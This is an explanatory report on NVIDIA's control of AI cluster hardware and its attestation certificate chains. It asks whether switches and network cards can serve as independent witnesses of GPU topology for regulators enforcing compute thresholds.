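# NVIDIA's control of AI chips and cluster networks, and the independence of evidence about how GPUs are connected

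## What NVIDIA supplies in an AI cluster, and what a topology witness does

An AI cluster is a large group of processors that share a fast network and can work together on one job, such as training a language model. Most of these processors are GPUs (graphics processing units), chips well suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results during training, so the network matters nearly as much as the chips. A cluster's topology describes which GPUs, network cards and switches are connected to each other, and the bandwidth of each link, which is how much data it can carry per second.

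NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of the GPUs in large AI clusters. It also sells switches and network cards that can connect them. Some existing and proposed AI rules depend on the size of a cluster, and a regulator enforcing such a rule needs evidence of how its GPUs are connected (its topology). The chips can supply part of that evidence as signed electronic statements. A careful regulator will want to confirm it with evidence from another source, and the network is the obvious one. But if NVIDIA also supplied the network, both sets of evidence may depend on the same company. Little published work directly examines how much a regulator could then rely on their agreement.

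### From one GPU to a whole cluster

The Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized computer that NVIDIA brought into full production in 2026, is a useful example because NVIDIA designed almost every chip in it. According to NVIDIA's technical account of the platform, the basic unit is a "superchip", a board with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, the general-purpose processor that schedules work and moves data. Two superchips go into a compute tray, which slides into the rack. The full rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so it holds 18 compute trays.

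The same rack holds nine switch trays for NVLink, NVIDIA's very fast link between GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Each tray has four switch chips, 36 in all, and any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. Engineers call this the scale-up network. NVIDIA's current specification lists 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU and 216 for the rack, down from 3.6 and 260 in its earlier account. The difference matters a little more to a regulator than it might to a buyer, because bandwidth is part of the topology and the supplier provides the figure for what a link should carry.

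NVLink switches also do some of the computing. They add up partial results from many GPUs as the data passes through, which reduces the GPUs' traffic. The network also tolerates change. According to NVIDIA, technicians can replace switch trays while the rack runs, racks can work when only partly full, and traffic takes another route when a switch goes offline. So a rack's topology will vary over time even if its operator is honest, and any scheme that treats each change as cheating will produce many false alarms.

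Traffic leaves the rack through network cards. NVIDIA's specification for the DGX-branded version of the rack lists 144 ConnectX-9 cards, two for each GPU, and 18 BlueField-4 units, one for each compute tray. BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, which runs networking, storage and security services separately from the tray's main CPUs. NVIDIA also supplies its base software, called DOCA. Together the cards and DPUs give each GPU 0.45 terabytes per second of bandwidth out of the rack, counting both directions, which is less than a sixth of what NVLink gives it inside. This drop in bandwidth makes the edge of the rack a real boundary in the topology, and the proposals to limit clusters rely on such boundaries.

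The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster. Cables connect network cards to leaf switches, which connect to spine switches that carry traffic between leaves. NVIDIA offers two product lines for this layer, Quantum-X800 for InfiniBand, a type of network that became established in supercomputing, and Spectrum-X for Ethernet, which most data centres use. According to NVIDIA, the newest Spectrum-X pairs the Spectrum-6 switch chip with the ConnectX-9 card. NVIDIA entered the scale-out business in 2020 by buying Mellanox, a maker of InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment, for about 7 billion dollars. Before the purchase, NVIDIA had GPUs and NVLink, and its customers got the rest of the network from other companies.

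Each network has its own management software. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager sets up the NVLink connections. An InfiniBand network needs a subnet manager, a program that finds every switch and card and works out the routes between them, and NVIDIA sells one as part of its UFM product. Ethernet switches each run their own operating system and mostly work out routes among themselves. Operators have more freedom in choosing Ethernet software, since NVIDIA describes Spectrum-6 as interoperable with open networking software. NVIDIA's Mission Control sits above all three and is used to configure racks and run the whole cluster.

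| Part | Job | Number in one NVL72 rack | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Does the arithmetic of training | 72 | NVIDIA |
| Vera CPU | Schedules work and moves data | 36 | NVIDIA |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | Joins the GPUs within the rack | 36, in nine trays | NVIDIA |
| ConnectX-9 network card | Joins the rack to the cluster | 144 | NVIDIA |
| BlueField-4 DPU | Runs network, storage and security services | 18 | NVIDIA |
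| InfiniBand leaf and spine switches | Join racks to one another | Outside the rack | NVIDIA |
| Ethernet leaf and spine switches | Join racks to one another | Outside the rack | NVIDIA or another company |

"Supplier" here means the company that designs and sells the part. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the Rubin GPU, and more than 80 partner companies build, integrate or support the racks.

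Clusters come in many sizes, and the industry's names for them don't reliably indicate size, so a rule about "pods" would need a definition of the term. NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD has eight NVL72 racks, with 576 GPUs in total. The Vera Rubin POD that Tom's Hardware describes has 40 racks but only 1,152 GPUs, because 16 of the racks are NVL72s and the others hold CPUs, storage, Ethernet switches and a separate kind of chip for running finished models. NVIDIA's reference design for a 100-megawatt site has about 40,000 GPUs.

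### Why a regulator wants the topology

Rules on AI training are mostly based on the number of computing operations used. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on self-reported figures from developers. None has an independent technical means of checking them.

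The arithmetic shows where topology comes in. The operations in a training run are roughly

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of GPUs, r the top speed of each one, u the fraction of that speed it really achieves, and t the length of the run. A GPU with a suitable meter could sign a statement of its own contribution, r × u × t. It has no way to sign for N, because N includes GPUs that may have said nothing. Take the 4 × 10^15 operations per second that NVIDIA lists for one Rubin GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, and suppose, generously, that it runs at full speed. One rack would then need about 400 days to reach the EU's threshold, and eight racks about 50. A developer who ran eight racks for 50 days and handed over the signed records of only one would present evidence that was genuine in every line, and short by a factor of eight.

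This is the problem of selective reporting, and it is the main reason *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives for wanting topology evidence. The report, which came out of a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, argues that measurements of training are complete only if the regulator also knows how the cluster was set up and which devices took part.

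Topology can also decide whether a rule applies at all. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, asked for reports on clusters that passed two tests: more than 10^20 operations per second, and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A single ConnectX-9 card carries 800, so any current cluster would pass the networking test easily. The computing test depends on which machines count as one cluster. At the 16-bit speed it takes 25,000 Rubin GPUs to reach 10^20. An operator with 30,000 would have had to report them as one cluster, and could have stayed under the line by declaring two separate clusters of 15,000. Only the cables between the two halves would show which description was true. (At the speed NVIDIA lists for training in its 4-bit format, fewer than 2,900 GPUs would be enough, so the result also depends heavily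 on which arithmetic a regulator counts.)

Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how their customers' GPUs connect, along with chip-hours and power use, for billing and to improve their service, and rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Each company's records cover only its own business, so they leave out clusters that a developer owns and runs privately. In those clusters, the developer being inspected also keeps the records.

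### Predefined pods and adjustable caps

A government might go beyond counting chips and limit how many anyone can connect. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this, which they would reserve for cases where the risk is high enough and the law allows it.

One is a predefined pod, or "fixed set", an idea they credit to earlier work by Kulp and others. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips and authorises each to connect at high bandwidth only to others in the group. Links outside the pod are slow enough to make it difficult to combine several pods for a large training run. A root of trust (the hardware component that holds a device's signing key and on which its other security claims depend) protects the list of members. The chips check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the network, and stop working if they find one.

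The alternative is an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. Each chip also stores a limit on how many others it may communicate with, or on the total bandwidth between them. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change the limit. Chips check the limit periodically, and if it has fallen, they cut connections until they comply.

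The pod is simpler to reason about but handles breakdowns badly. Chips and switches in large clusters fail regularly, and a group with fixed membership needs a secure way to admit replacements, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question. The cap makes replacement easier, but it can be changed remotely, so an attacker who can forge the regulator's instruction can raise the limit.

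Neither design settles which component should watch the topology, and the network's supplier matters to that choice. An operator's management software already collects information from across the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA programs: UFM for the network, DCGM for monitoring GPUs, and NCCL, the library that training programs use to pass data between GPUs. They think using this software may be the easiest approach if the operator cooperates. But the operator also runs the software, and they doubt that a regulator could rely on it without creating easy ways to tamper. Monitoring is harder still when the equipment comes from several suppliers, each with its own tools.

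The devices themselves are harder to alter, but a switch or network card receives information only about the devices directly attached to it, and a server's CPU has little information beyond its own network ports. A regulator would have to piece the map together from many local reports. Every cable has two ends, which gives some protection against omissions. If the operator leaves a GPU out of the declaration, the GPU sends no report, but the switch at the other end of its cable still has an occupied port that matches nothing in the declaration. To hide the GPU, the operator must also falsify the switch's report, or leave the switch out and then account for the ports on every device that connects to it. This is an inference from how networks work, and nobody seems to have tested it on a real cluster, but it is the basic reason to want a *topology witness*, a device or party other than the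 GPU in question whose evidence can confirm or contradict the declared topology.

Encryption could also be used to control the links. If high-performance chips encrypted everything they sent to one another, whoever issued the keys would decide which chips could form a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that NVIDIA's H100 GPU could encrypt its traffic with the CPU but would probably need extra hardware to do the same on NVLink. NVIDIA now lists NVLink encryption among the features of the Vera Rubin rack, but presents it as protection for customers' data and models and does not mention a regulator holding the keys.

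Under all these schemes, two clusters that look separate could still train one model through a low-bandwidth connection, which limits what a topology map can prove. Developers can split training so that each group of chips works through different data and only occasionally shares averaged gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to bridge the clusters, which is far easier than compromising every chip. Methods for training across distant sites keep reducing the bandwidth that such a bridge needs. So a regulator has to account for slow and unusual links as well as fast ones, including any that run through a CPU or an ordinary network card.

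### How a device proves what it is running

Evidence from a switch or a GPU is useful only if the regulator can tell that it came from a real device in a known condition. The usual technique is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and its firmware (the low-level software built into it) or configuration, and someone elsewhere checks the statement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, provides the standard vocabulary. Attestation typically has five steps.

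1. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in the device and issues a certificate saying that the key belongs to a genuine product.
2. Whoever wants to check the device sends it a nonce, an unpredictable number for use only once.
3. The device takes measurements of itself, usually short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the nonce.
4. The checker uses the certificate to confirm the signature, makes sure the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with published correct values.
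5. The checker signs a result, and the party that asked for the check decides what to do about it.

In the third step, the part of the device that measures should be separate from the part it measures, and harder to modify. Otherwise corrupt firmware could write its own clean report. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that values signed along with a nonce may be much older than the signature, for instance if the device recorded them at startup. The nonce shows only that the device signed after the request arrived. A record of connections from startup would not show that someone moved a cable an hour later.

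The architecture gives each party to this exchange a role. The last column of the table below applies these roles to a Vera Rubin rack under inspection, though the regulator's place in it is hypothetical.

| Role | What it does | Who would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence about itself | A GPU, CPU or network card |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester and its key are genuine | NVIDIA, as manufacturer |
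| Reference value provider | Supplies the correct measurements for comparison | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | NVIDIA's attestation service, or a checker that someone else runs |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The regulator |

NVIDIA says that its remote attestation service lets customers confirm that a rack's CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers match reference measurements "supplied by NVIDIA". Customers can also verify these components without connecting to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA then no longer does the comparison, but the reference measurements still come from NVIDIA.

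The architecture allows this concentration. Birkholz and colleagues say that one entity can hold any combination of roles. This is often sensible in the settings they have in mind, since a bank that checks its own laptops already trusts the manufacturer and is worried about intruders. They also suggest that owners might run their own endorser, which would vouch only for the machines they own, because someone with physical possession of a device has more ways to attack it. In AI regulation, however, the cluster's owner is the party with a motive to deceive, so a regulator would not want the endorser to be under the owner's control.

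The architecture also describes a composite device, a machine with several attesters inside it, such as a large router with many slots. Each slot signs evidence about itself. One of them, the lead attester, collects this evidence, sends it to the verifier, and produces the evidence about the layout of the whole device. If a regulator treated a rack or a cluster as one composite device, it might receive hundreds of valid signatures on the parts and still depend on a single signer for evidence of how they are connected.

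### Four questions about independence

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Neither they nor O'Gara and colleagues say when two attesters count as independent of each other. For topology evidence, four questions can serve as a working definition, though they rest on analysis rather than on any standard: who made the witness, who signs for it, who controls its software, and who could compel or pay someone to falsify its evidence. A witness is independent of a GPU to the extent that the answers for the witness differ from those for the GPU.

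Whether two devices share a maker matters for honest mistakes as well as dishonesty, because a company that reuses a design also reuses its faults. Competing companies may design two chips but have TSMC manufacture both, which makes the chips independent in design but not in manufacture. NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion program lets other companies' accelerators join its NVLink network, so an NVIDIA switch may report on another company's chip.

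Who signs for a device is a separate question from who makes it, because the two are not always the same company. If another company's switch held a certificate from NVIDIA, someone who stole NVIDIA's signing key could impersonate both the switch and the GPU. A second company could also check an NVIDIA device and sign for it, and that device would then have the same maker as the GPU but a different signer.

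The operator often controls a switch's software, because the data centre's staff choose which version it runs, hold its passwords and write its configuration. An Ethernet switch from a company with no ties to NVIDIA may do well on the questions about making and signing, and still report whatever the cluster's owner has set it to report. How far attestation can prevent that depends on whether the signed measurements cover the configuration or only the firmware.

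The question about compulsion and payment is the least technical of the four and probably the hardest to answer. NVIDIA has obligations to American courts and agencies, and so does any other American switch company, so a regulator elsewhere could buy from two suppliers that the same government can compel. Payment is a separate worry because the biggest cluster owners are also the biggest customers of the companies that would supply evidence about them.

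The answers also depend on what the regulator suspects. If the concern is that a developer is hiding racks, an NVLink switch whose firmware only NVIDIA can sign is a fairly good witness, because the developer can't easily rewrite the firmware and NVIDIA has no evident reason to help the developer. But the switch adds very little to what the GPU has already reported if the concern is a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware, a stolen NVIDIA key, or a secret government order to NVIDIA. Having more switches, or switches whose reports agree, doesn't change this.

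## Who signs for NVIDIA's GPUs, switches and network cards

A signature shows only that someone holds a particular secret key. To connect that key to a genuine NVIDIA product, a verifier needs a certificate chain. Each certificate contains a public key and is signed with the secret key of the certificate above it. The root certificate at the top is signed with its own key, so the verifier must already have a trusted copy of it. Companies usually put several intermediate certificates between the root and the products, so they can keep the root key locked away and rarely use it while factories use keys lower in the chain every day.

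NVIDIA describes the chains for its networking products in *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a manual it first released in 2023 and updated to version 6.0 in 2026. Its GPUs have less public documentation, and outside researchers have had to work out part of how they operate.

### The GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), one such effort, analyzes the security of the mode in which NVIDIA's GPUs protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. Attestation in this mode works roughly as follows.

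1. The GPU returns a signed report of its measurements, together with its certificates.
2. The verifier follows five certificates from the GPU's key up to an NVIDIA root, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
3. The report identifies the versions of the GPU's driver and of its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier uses these to fetch the matching *reference integrity manifests*, signed lists of correct measurements, from NVIDIA.
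4. Each manifest comes with a certificate chain of its own. The verifier completes this chain with a root certificate for manifests, which it stores locally, and then checks the manifest's signature.
5. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch is enough to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A GPU therefore passes based on two NVIDIA certificate chains, one for the chip and one for the list of correct values. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for its own attestation service, the chip's chain expires on 31 December 9999, while the chains for the two manifests expire in late 2027. If a GPU's key leaks, the verifier can't wait for the chip's certificate to expire and has to learn from NVIDIA that it is no longer valid.

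*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also concludes that the proprietary design and lack of public specifications make it hard for outsiders to verify the whole system. So someone who checks every certificate correctly still relies on NVIDIA's account of how the chip protects its key.

### ConnectX and BlueField cards

The network cards use longer chains. According to NVIDIA, a ConnectX-9 has six certificates, numbered from L1 at the top to L6 at the bottom. The card's firmware image contains L1 to L3. The factory adds L4 and stores it in write-protected memory. Each time the card starts, its hardware root of trust and its most privileged code generate L5 and L6, which are lost when the power goes off. The card signs its measurements with L6's key.

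This design follows an industry standard called DICE, in which each stage of startup certifies the next. L5 contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware that can be changed. L6 contains a hash of the firmware that the card then runs. If an attacker loads altered firmware, the hash in L5 or L6 should change while L4 stays the same, and a verifier would see that the card is genuine but running the wrong code.

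A card that sends its whole certificate chain includes a copy of the root certificate. A careful verifier ignores that copy and uses one it obtained separately, because a counterfeit card could send a counterfeit root.

NVIDIA gives BlueField-3 the same six levels, and the older ConnectX-7 has a seventh. A BlueField card also has more than one signer. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains that an internal root of trust covers the card's main processor and network functions. A separate security chip covers the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets staff manage the hardware remotely. BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 both keep NVIDIA's chain in slot 0 and leave other slots for customers' chains.

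Version 6.0 of NVIDIA's manual lists the products that support the signing protocol: the NVLink 6 switch chip, ConnectX-7, -8 and -9, BlueField-3, and NVIDIA's external security chips. The list omits BlueField-4, which is in every Vera Rubin rack. The manual may just be out of date, but a regulator planning to inspect such a rack would need to ask whether BlueField-4 supports the protocol. The list also omits the Quantum and Spectrum switch chips that connect racks. But NVIDIA's software for InfiniBand switches has attestation commands for the TPM, a security chip fitted to some models, so those switches can sign for at least part of their software.

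### The NVLink switch

Which chip signs for an NVLink switch depends on the generation. In the switch tray of the GB200, the Blackwell-generation rack that came before Vera Rubin, a neighbouring security chip called the external root of trust holds the signing key and signs in place of the switch chip. It measures its own firmware and both copies of the switch's firmware image, which are stored in separate flash memories. The certificates of all these security chips chain to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else.

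The newer NVLink 6 switch chip has its own certificates. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists two values that should match the hashes in the chip's L5 and L6 certificates, which implies a certificate chain like the ConnectX-9's. The switch chip in a Vera Rubin rack can therefore sign for itself and no longer needs a neighbouring component to sign for it. NVIDIA is the endorser in both generations.

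An outside verifier reaches these chips only indirectly. On the GB200 tray, according to NVIDIA, the BMC collects signed measurements from five security chips: its own, those of two switch chips, one for the tray's CPU firmware and one for a programmable chip. The verifier fetches the measurements from the BMC or through the switch's operating system. It supplies a nonce so that a corrupt BMC could not simply replay an old report, but the BMC could still withhold a new one. The verifier also needs a login to the tray, and in a cluster under inspection the operator controls the logins.

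### The TPM in the switch tray

A TPM, or trusted platform module, is a standard security chip that stores keys and records the software a computer loaded at startup. In the GB200 switch tray, it signs for the switch operating system's bootloaders and some of the startup settings. NVIDIA documents the TPM's certificate chain more fully than any of the others. The levels below come from NVIDIA's March 2026 manual. "CA" means certificate authority, and "ICA" means intermediate certificate authority.

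| Level | Name | Who certifies it | Where the key is |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | NVIDIA Identity Root CA | Itself | An internal NVIDIA service that manages the root |
| L2 | TPM Identity ICA | L1 | A key store at NVIDIA's headquarters |
| L3 | Provisioning facility ICA | L2 | The facility that prepares the devices |
| L4 | Initial Attestation Key (IAK) | L3 | Inside the TPM |
| Outside the chain | Endorsement Key (EK) | The TPM's manufacturer | Inside the TPM |

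Suppose a regulator requests evidence from a tray of what it loaded. The TPM signs a statement, called a quote, with its Initial Attestation Key. The regulator checks the quote against the L4 certificate, then checks that a facility's L3 certificate signed L4, that the TPM Identity ICA signed L3, and that the root signed L2. Each manufacturing facility has more than one L3 authority. NVIDIA could therefore revoke one facility's certificate without affecting trays made at other facilities.

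When these four devices leave the factory, the Endorsement Key is their only key certified by a company other than NVIDIA. It offers limited independence because it can decrypt but cannot sign, so a different key must sign the quotes. It is meant to prove possession of a particular TPM. A verifier can encrypt a secret that only that TPM can recover, and standard TPM procedures use this to confirm that an attestation key is inside the same chip. In principle, the TPM maker's certification would let a regulator confirm that the chip is genuine. It would not show that the chip is in an NVIDIA switch tray or that the tray is running the right software. The commands that NVIDIA documents for the tray return the Initial Attestation Key's certificate and the quotes, and do not mention the Endorsement Key.

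### One root, or one company

NVIDIA calls the root above the TPM "common", which suggests that other products share it. The GPU's chain ends in an NVIDIA root, but it is unclear from NVIDIA's public documents whether the two roots are the same certificate.

NVIDIA may use several root certificates. Its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a root called "NVIDIA Platform Identity CA". Below it are an intermediate certificate for Vera Rubin switch trays and four more that appear to correspond to the facility level. This could be a new root or a new name for the old one. NVIDIA's certificate site also has a page for a separate "device" root, and the reference manifests have their own roots. A regulator with a GPU and a switch tray could quickly find out whether the two share a root by computing the SHA-256 fingerprint of the root above the GPU and comparing it with the one NVIDIA publishes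 for the platform root.

The answer matters because sharing a root and sharing a company are different degrees of dependence. If two devices' chains meet at some level, whoever controls the key there can create false identities for both devices. The chains of two TPMs from one facility may meet at L3, and those of TPMs from different facilities meet at L2. L2 is specific to TPMs, so a GPU's chain and a TPM's chain can meet only at the root, if they meet at all.

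If the chains never meet, a thief would have to steal two keys to do that. Separate roots would also let the regulator reject the switches' evidence if it lost confidence in their root, and go on accepting the GPUs' evidence. With a shared root, it would have to reject both.

But the same NVIDIA management sets the rules for both the GPU and network roots, even if they are separate. The same government can give orders about both, and the same internal service may well store both keys (NVIDIA does not say which roots its root service holds). A regulator worried about theft would gain something by asking NVIDIA to keep the roots apart, and this would probably be a small burden for NVIDIA. But separate roots would hardly protect against a decision by NVIDIA itself.

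### Endorser and source of the correct values

NVIDIA says that it "acts as the Endorser for attested devices" for its networking products and is also the reference value provider. It presents this as a help to others who want to build their own verifiers, and in a sense it is, since a verifier needs correct values to compare measurements with.

As endorser, NVIDIA says that a key belongs to a real ConnectX-9, and as reference value provider, it says which firmware the device should be running. If different parties filled these roles, the second might notice something that the first had missed or concealed. With NVIDIA in both roles, the check is poor at catching a fault in firmware that NVIDIA released, because NVIDIA would have published the faulty version's hash as correct and every device running it would pass.

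The reference value provider also influences what the verifier compares. NVIDIA chooses which measurements to leave out of its manifests for the switch tray, and it tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. It has good reason to leave out serial numbers, for example, because they differ on every device and can't match a common list.

NVIDIA says the manifests for its networking products use a format called CoRIM and have a hierarchy of three certificates: a root for manifests, an authority for each product below it, and a signer that signs the manifests. The IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page, works through a real manifest for a version of the ConnectX-7's firmware. The manifest contains five reference values: a version number and four hashes. Its signer's certificate is valid from the start of 2025 to the end of 2039, so anyone who saved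 the manifest can use it to check that firmware until then, unless NVIDIA revokes the certificate.

The GPUs, NVLink switch chips and ConnectX-9 cards in a Vera Rubin rack add up to 252 devices that can each return a signed report. NVIDIA would vouch for all 252 keys and also supply the values used to decide whether the reports are acceptable.

### The services behind the certificates

NVIDIA's remote attestation service returns a signed token that records, for each GPU, whether the measurements matched, the signature was valid and the certificates were still valid. Other companies build on this service. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced a library that collects evidence from GPUs and older NVLink switches and sends it to NVIDIA's service for checking. Intel's service also forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA by default, and returns an error if NVIDIA's service is down.

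A second service distributes reference manifests to anyone who asks. According to the IETF's wiki page, a verifier can request a list of the available manifests and then download the one for a particular product and version. The list covers GPU drivers, GPU firmware, switches and network cards. In April 2025 the ConnectX-7 was the only product with a manifest in the CoRIM format. NVIDIA has since added ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. It also publishes the ConnectX manifests alongside the firmware.

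NVIDIA uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) for revocation. The verifier sends a query about a certificate, with a nonce, and NVIDIA returns a signed answer that the certificate is good or revoked. Some certificates, such as the signer certificate for ConnectX-7 manifests, also give the location of a revocation list, a file that a verifier can download and keep.

NVIDIA Device Identity Services, a public site, holds root and intermediate certificates, the certificate chain for manifests, certificate policies, instructions for checking a certificate, and a page for reporting a compromised key. A regulator would want to get the root certificates from this site or directly from NVIDIA, not from the operator, for the same reason that it should ignore a root certificate that a device sends.

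### What works without a connection to NVIDIA

A regulator can do most of the checking on its own computer, including verifying a signature, following a chain to a saved root and comparing measurements with a saved manifest. The *Quick Start Guide* for NVIDIA's verifier of GPUs and NVLink switches describes both a local and a remote mode. For the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA also publishes instructions for removing the first six bytes of the manifest, opening it with the publicly available tool cocli and comparing the contents with what the tray reported.

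The manifests don't have to come over a live connection either. NVIDIA's signature protects them from alteration, so a regulator could accept copies on a disk, or even from the operator, as long as it obtained the manifest root separately. The regulator would need a new manifest for every new firmware version. A few values are harder to get, such as the hashes in the ConnectX-7's startup certificates, for which NVIDIA provides a manifest only "upon request".

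The main reason to stay online is to check whether NVIDIA has revoked a key. A regulator using a revocation list saved last month would accept a key that NVIDIA revoked last week. An OCSP response is current, but someone has to request it from NVIDIA. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that checks the evidence without sending it to NVIDIA, but it still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and certificate status.

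Checking the evidence locally gives the regulator some independence from NVIDIA. NVIDIA can't interrupt the check, return a false result, or learn from the evidence which devices the regulator is examining. But NVIDIA still decides which keys are genuine and which measurements are correct.

### Which roles a regulator could fill

| Device | Who signs for it | Source of reference values | Possible verifier |
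|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's manifest service | NVIDIA's remote service, or a local verifier that someone else runs |
| NVLink switch in a GB200 tray | NVIDIA, through an external security chip | NVIDIA's manifests for the tray's update packages | Anyone with a login to the tray, NVIDIA's root and the manifests |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's manifests | Anyone with access to the evidence, NVIDIA's root and the manifests |
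| ConnectX-7, -8 or -9 card | NVIDIA, plus a customer if it adds a chain | NVIDIA's manifest service or firmware releases | As above |
| BlueField-3 DPU | NVIDIA, plus a customer if it adds a chain | NVIDIA's manifest service | As above |
| TPM in a GB200 switch tray | NVIDIA for the key that signs, the TPM's maker for the Endorsement Key | NVIDIA | Anyone with a login to the switch's operating system, NVIDIA's root and the correct values |

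A regulator could fill every cell in the last column itself if it had NVIDIA's roots and manifests and could make the operator hand over the evidence. This would take some engineering, because the products use different manifest formats and different ways of collecting reports, but NVIDIA has published much of what a verifier needs.

The regulator could fill the reference-value column only with a weaker substitute: measurements that an inspector records from each device on the first visit and compares with those from later visits. A match would show that the device runs the same firmware as before, but not that the firmware was sound to begin with. To establish that, the regulator would need NVIDIA's cooperation to examine the source code, build the firmware from it and confirm that the result has the same hash as the firmware on the device.

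The table lists NVIDIA as the signer for everything except the TPM's Endorsement Key and any chain that a customer adds. The Endorsement Key can't sign a report, and in an inspection the customer is usually the cluster's operator.

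## What the signed statements say about how GPUs are connected

A switch can run genuine firmware while connected to the wrong hardware. The firmware hash it signs should be the same whether it joins 72 GPUs in a rack or sits on a test bench with none. A regulator that checks the hash and the certificate chain therefore learns that a real switch is running approved code, but it needs signed evidence about connections to learn what is at the other end of each cable. Among the NVIDIA products examined here, only the eight-GPU Hopper server has a documented check of that kind.

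### The GB200 switch tray

NVIDIA lists what each security chip in the GB200 switch tray signs for.

| Signed item | What it is | What signs for it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC image | Software of the tray's management controller | External root of trust |
| FPGA bitstream | Configuration of a programmable chip on the tray | External root of trust |
| UEFI binary | Startup firmware of the tray's CPU | External root of trust |
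| NVSwitch firmware image | Firmware of the NVLink switch chips | External root of trust |
| Bootloaders and some UEFI settings | Programs and settings that start NVOS, the switch's operating system | TPM |

The signed statements don't include a wiring map. The closest item is the hash of the switch firmware, which contains code that runs the ports, but that hash doesn't change when someone connects a GPU to a port. The TPM adds little about how GPUs are connected. NVIDIA says that attestation of the tray covers TPM registers 0 and 7, which hold hashes of the core startup firmware, drivers and security settings, all recorded while the tray starts.

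A regulator that is satisfied that a switch runs trustworthy firmware could learn about the wiring indirectly, by querying the switch for its active ports and relying on the answer. For the GB200 tray, this requires two further assumptions. The first is that NVOS, which would relay the answer, is trustworthy and properly configured. The table includes only the programs that start NVOS, not NVOS itself or the administrator's settings. The startup settings may force the tray to load only an operating system that NVIDIA has signed, which would help, but the administrator works for the operator and could still change the configuration afterwards. The second assumption is that the answer came from the switch that passed the check, not from another machine on the operator's network.

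### Network cards and InfiniBand switches

The ConnectX-9 signs a longer list of measurements. NVIDIA's table has 51 numbered entries, of which 31 are reserved and empty. The other 20 record firmware hashes, version numbers, hashes of configuration settings, hardware identifiers and the status of debugging permissions. None of them records a neighbouring device, a cable or the speed of a link.

Four of the entries are hashes of configuration settings, and it isn't clear from their names whether any of those settings depend on the network. But NVIDIA publishes reference values for all four. A published value has to match on every card with the same firmware and settings, so it can't depend on what a particular customer has plugged in. The same is true of any measurement with a common reference value, on any device.

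One of the entries that NVIDIA omits from its manifests is a hash of the "instance-based hardware configuration", which could differ from card to card. Nothing in its description suggests that it depends on the card's connections. Even if it did, a regulator could see only that something had changed, because a hash can't be turned back into a list of neighbours.

The debugging entry records whether anyone has applied a debug token, a permission that can unlock special firmware, since the card last reset. The reference value has every bit clear, so a card with an active token fails the comparison. This check is useful because debug firmware might misreport a card's connections. However, the entry only covers the time since the last reset, which limits its value when the operator can reset the card.

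NVIDIA says attestation serves the same purpose for BlueField-3 as for its ConnectX cards and the NVLink 6 switch chip, which is to provide assurance that nobody has misconfigured the device and that it runs the expected software. The argument about common reference values also applies to BlueField-3. A regulator should still check each of BlueField-3's own measurements, because any record of a DPU's peers would be valuable.

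There is less evidence for InfiniBand switches. The attestation chapter in NVIDIA's June 2026 manual for them covers only the TPM, whose records are about startup. The manual separately covers link discovery, by which devices announce themselves to their neighbours.

### Why one product checks its connections

The exception comes from a decision about which parts of a server a customer has to trust. In confidential computing, a customer's work runs inside a confidential virtual machine, an encrypted area that the server's owner can't read or alter. The trust boundary contains the components that may handle the customer's data unencrypted.

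NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its multi-GPU verifier explains that NVLink and the NVLink switches are normally outside this boundary. A GPU encrypts data before sending it over NVLink, and the receiving GPU decrypts it, so a counterfeit switch between them would handle only ciphertext. The encryption passes through the GPU's copy engine, which adds delay and can slow some workloads.

Protected PCIe mode avoids this overhead by placing NVLink inside the trust boundary. (PCIe is the standard connection between a server's CPU and its GPUs.) The GPUs send unencrypted data over NVLink, while the virtual machine remains confidential. All the GPUs in the server must use this mode and belong to a single virtual machine.

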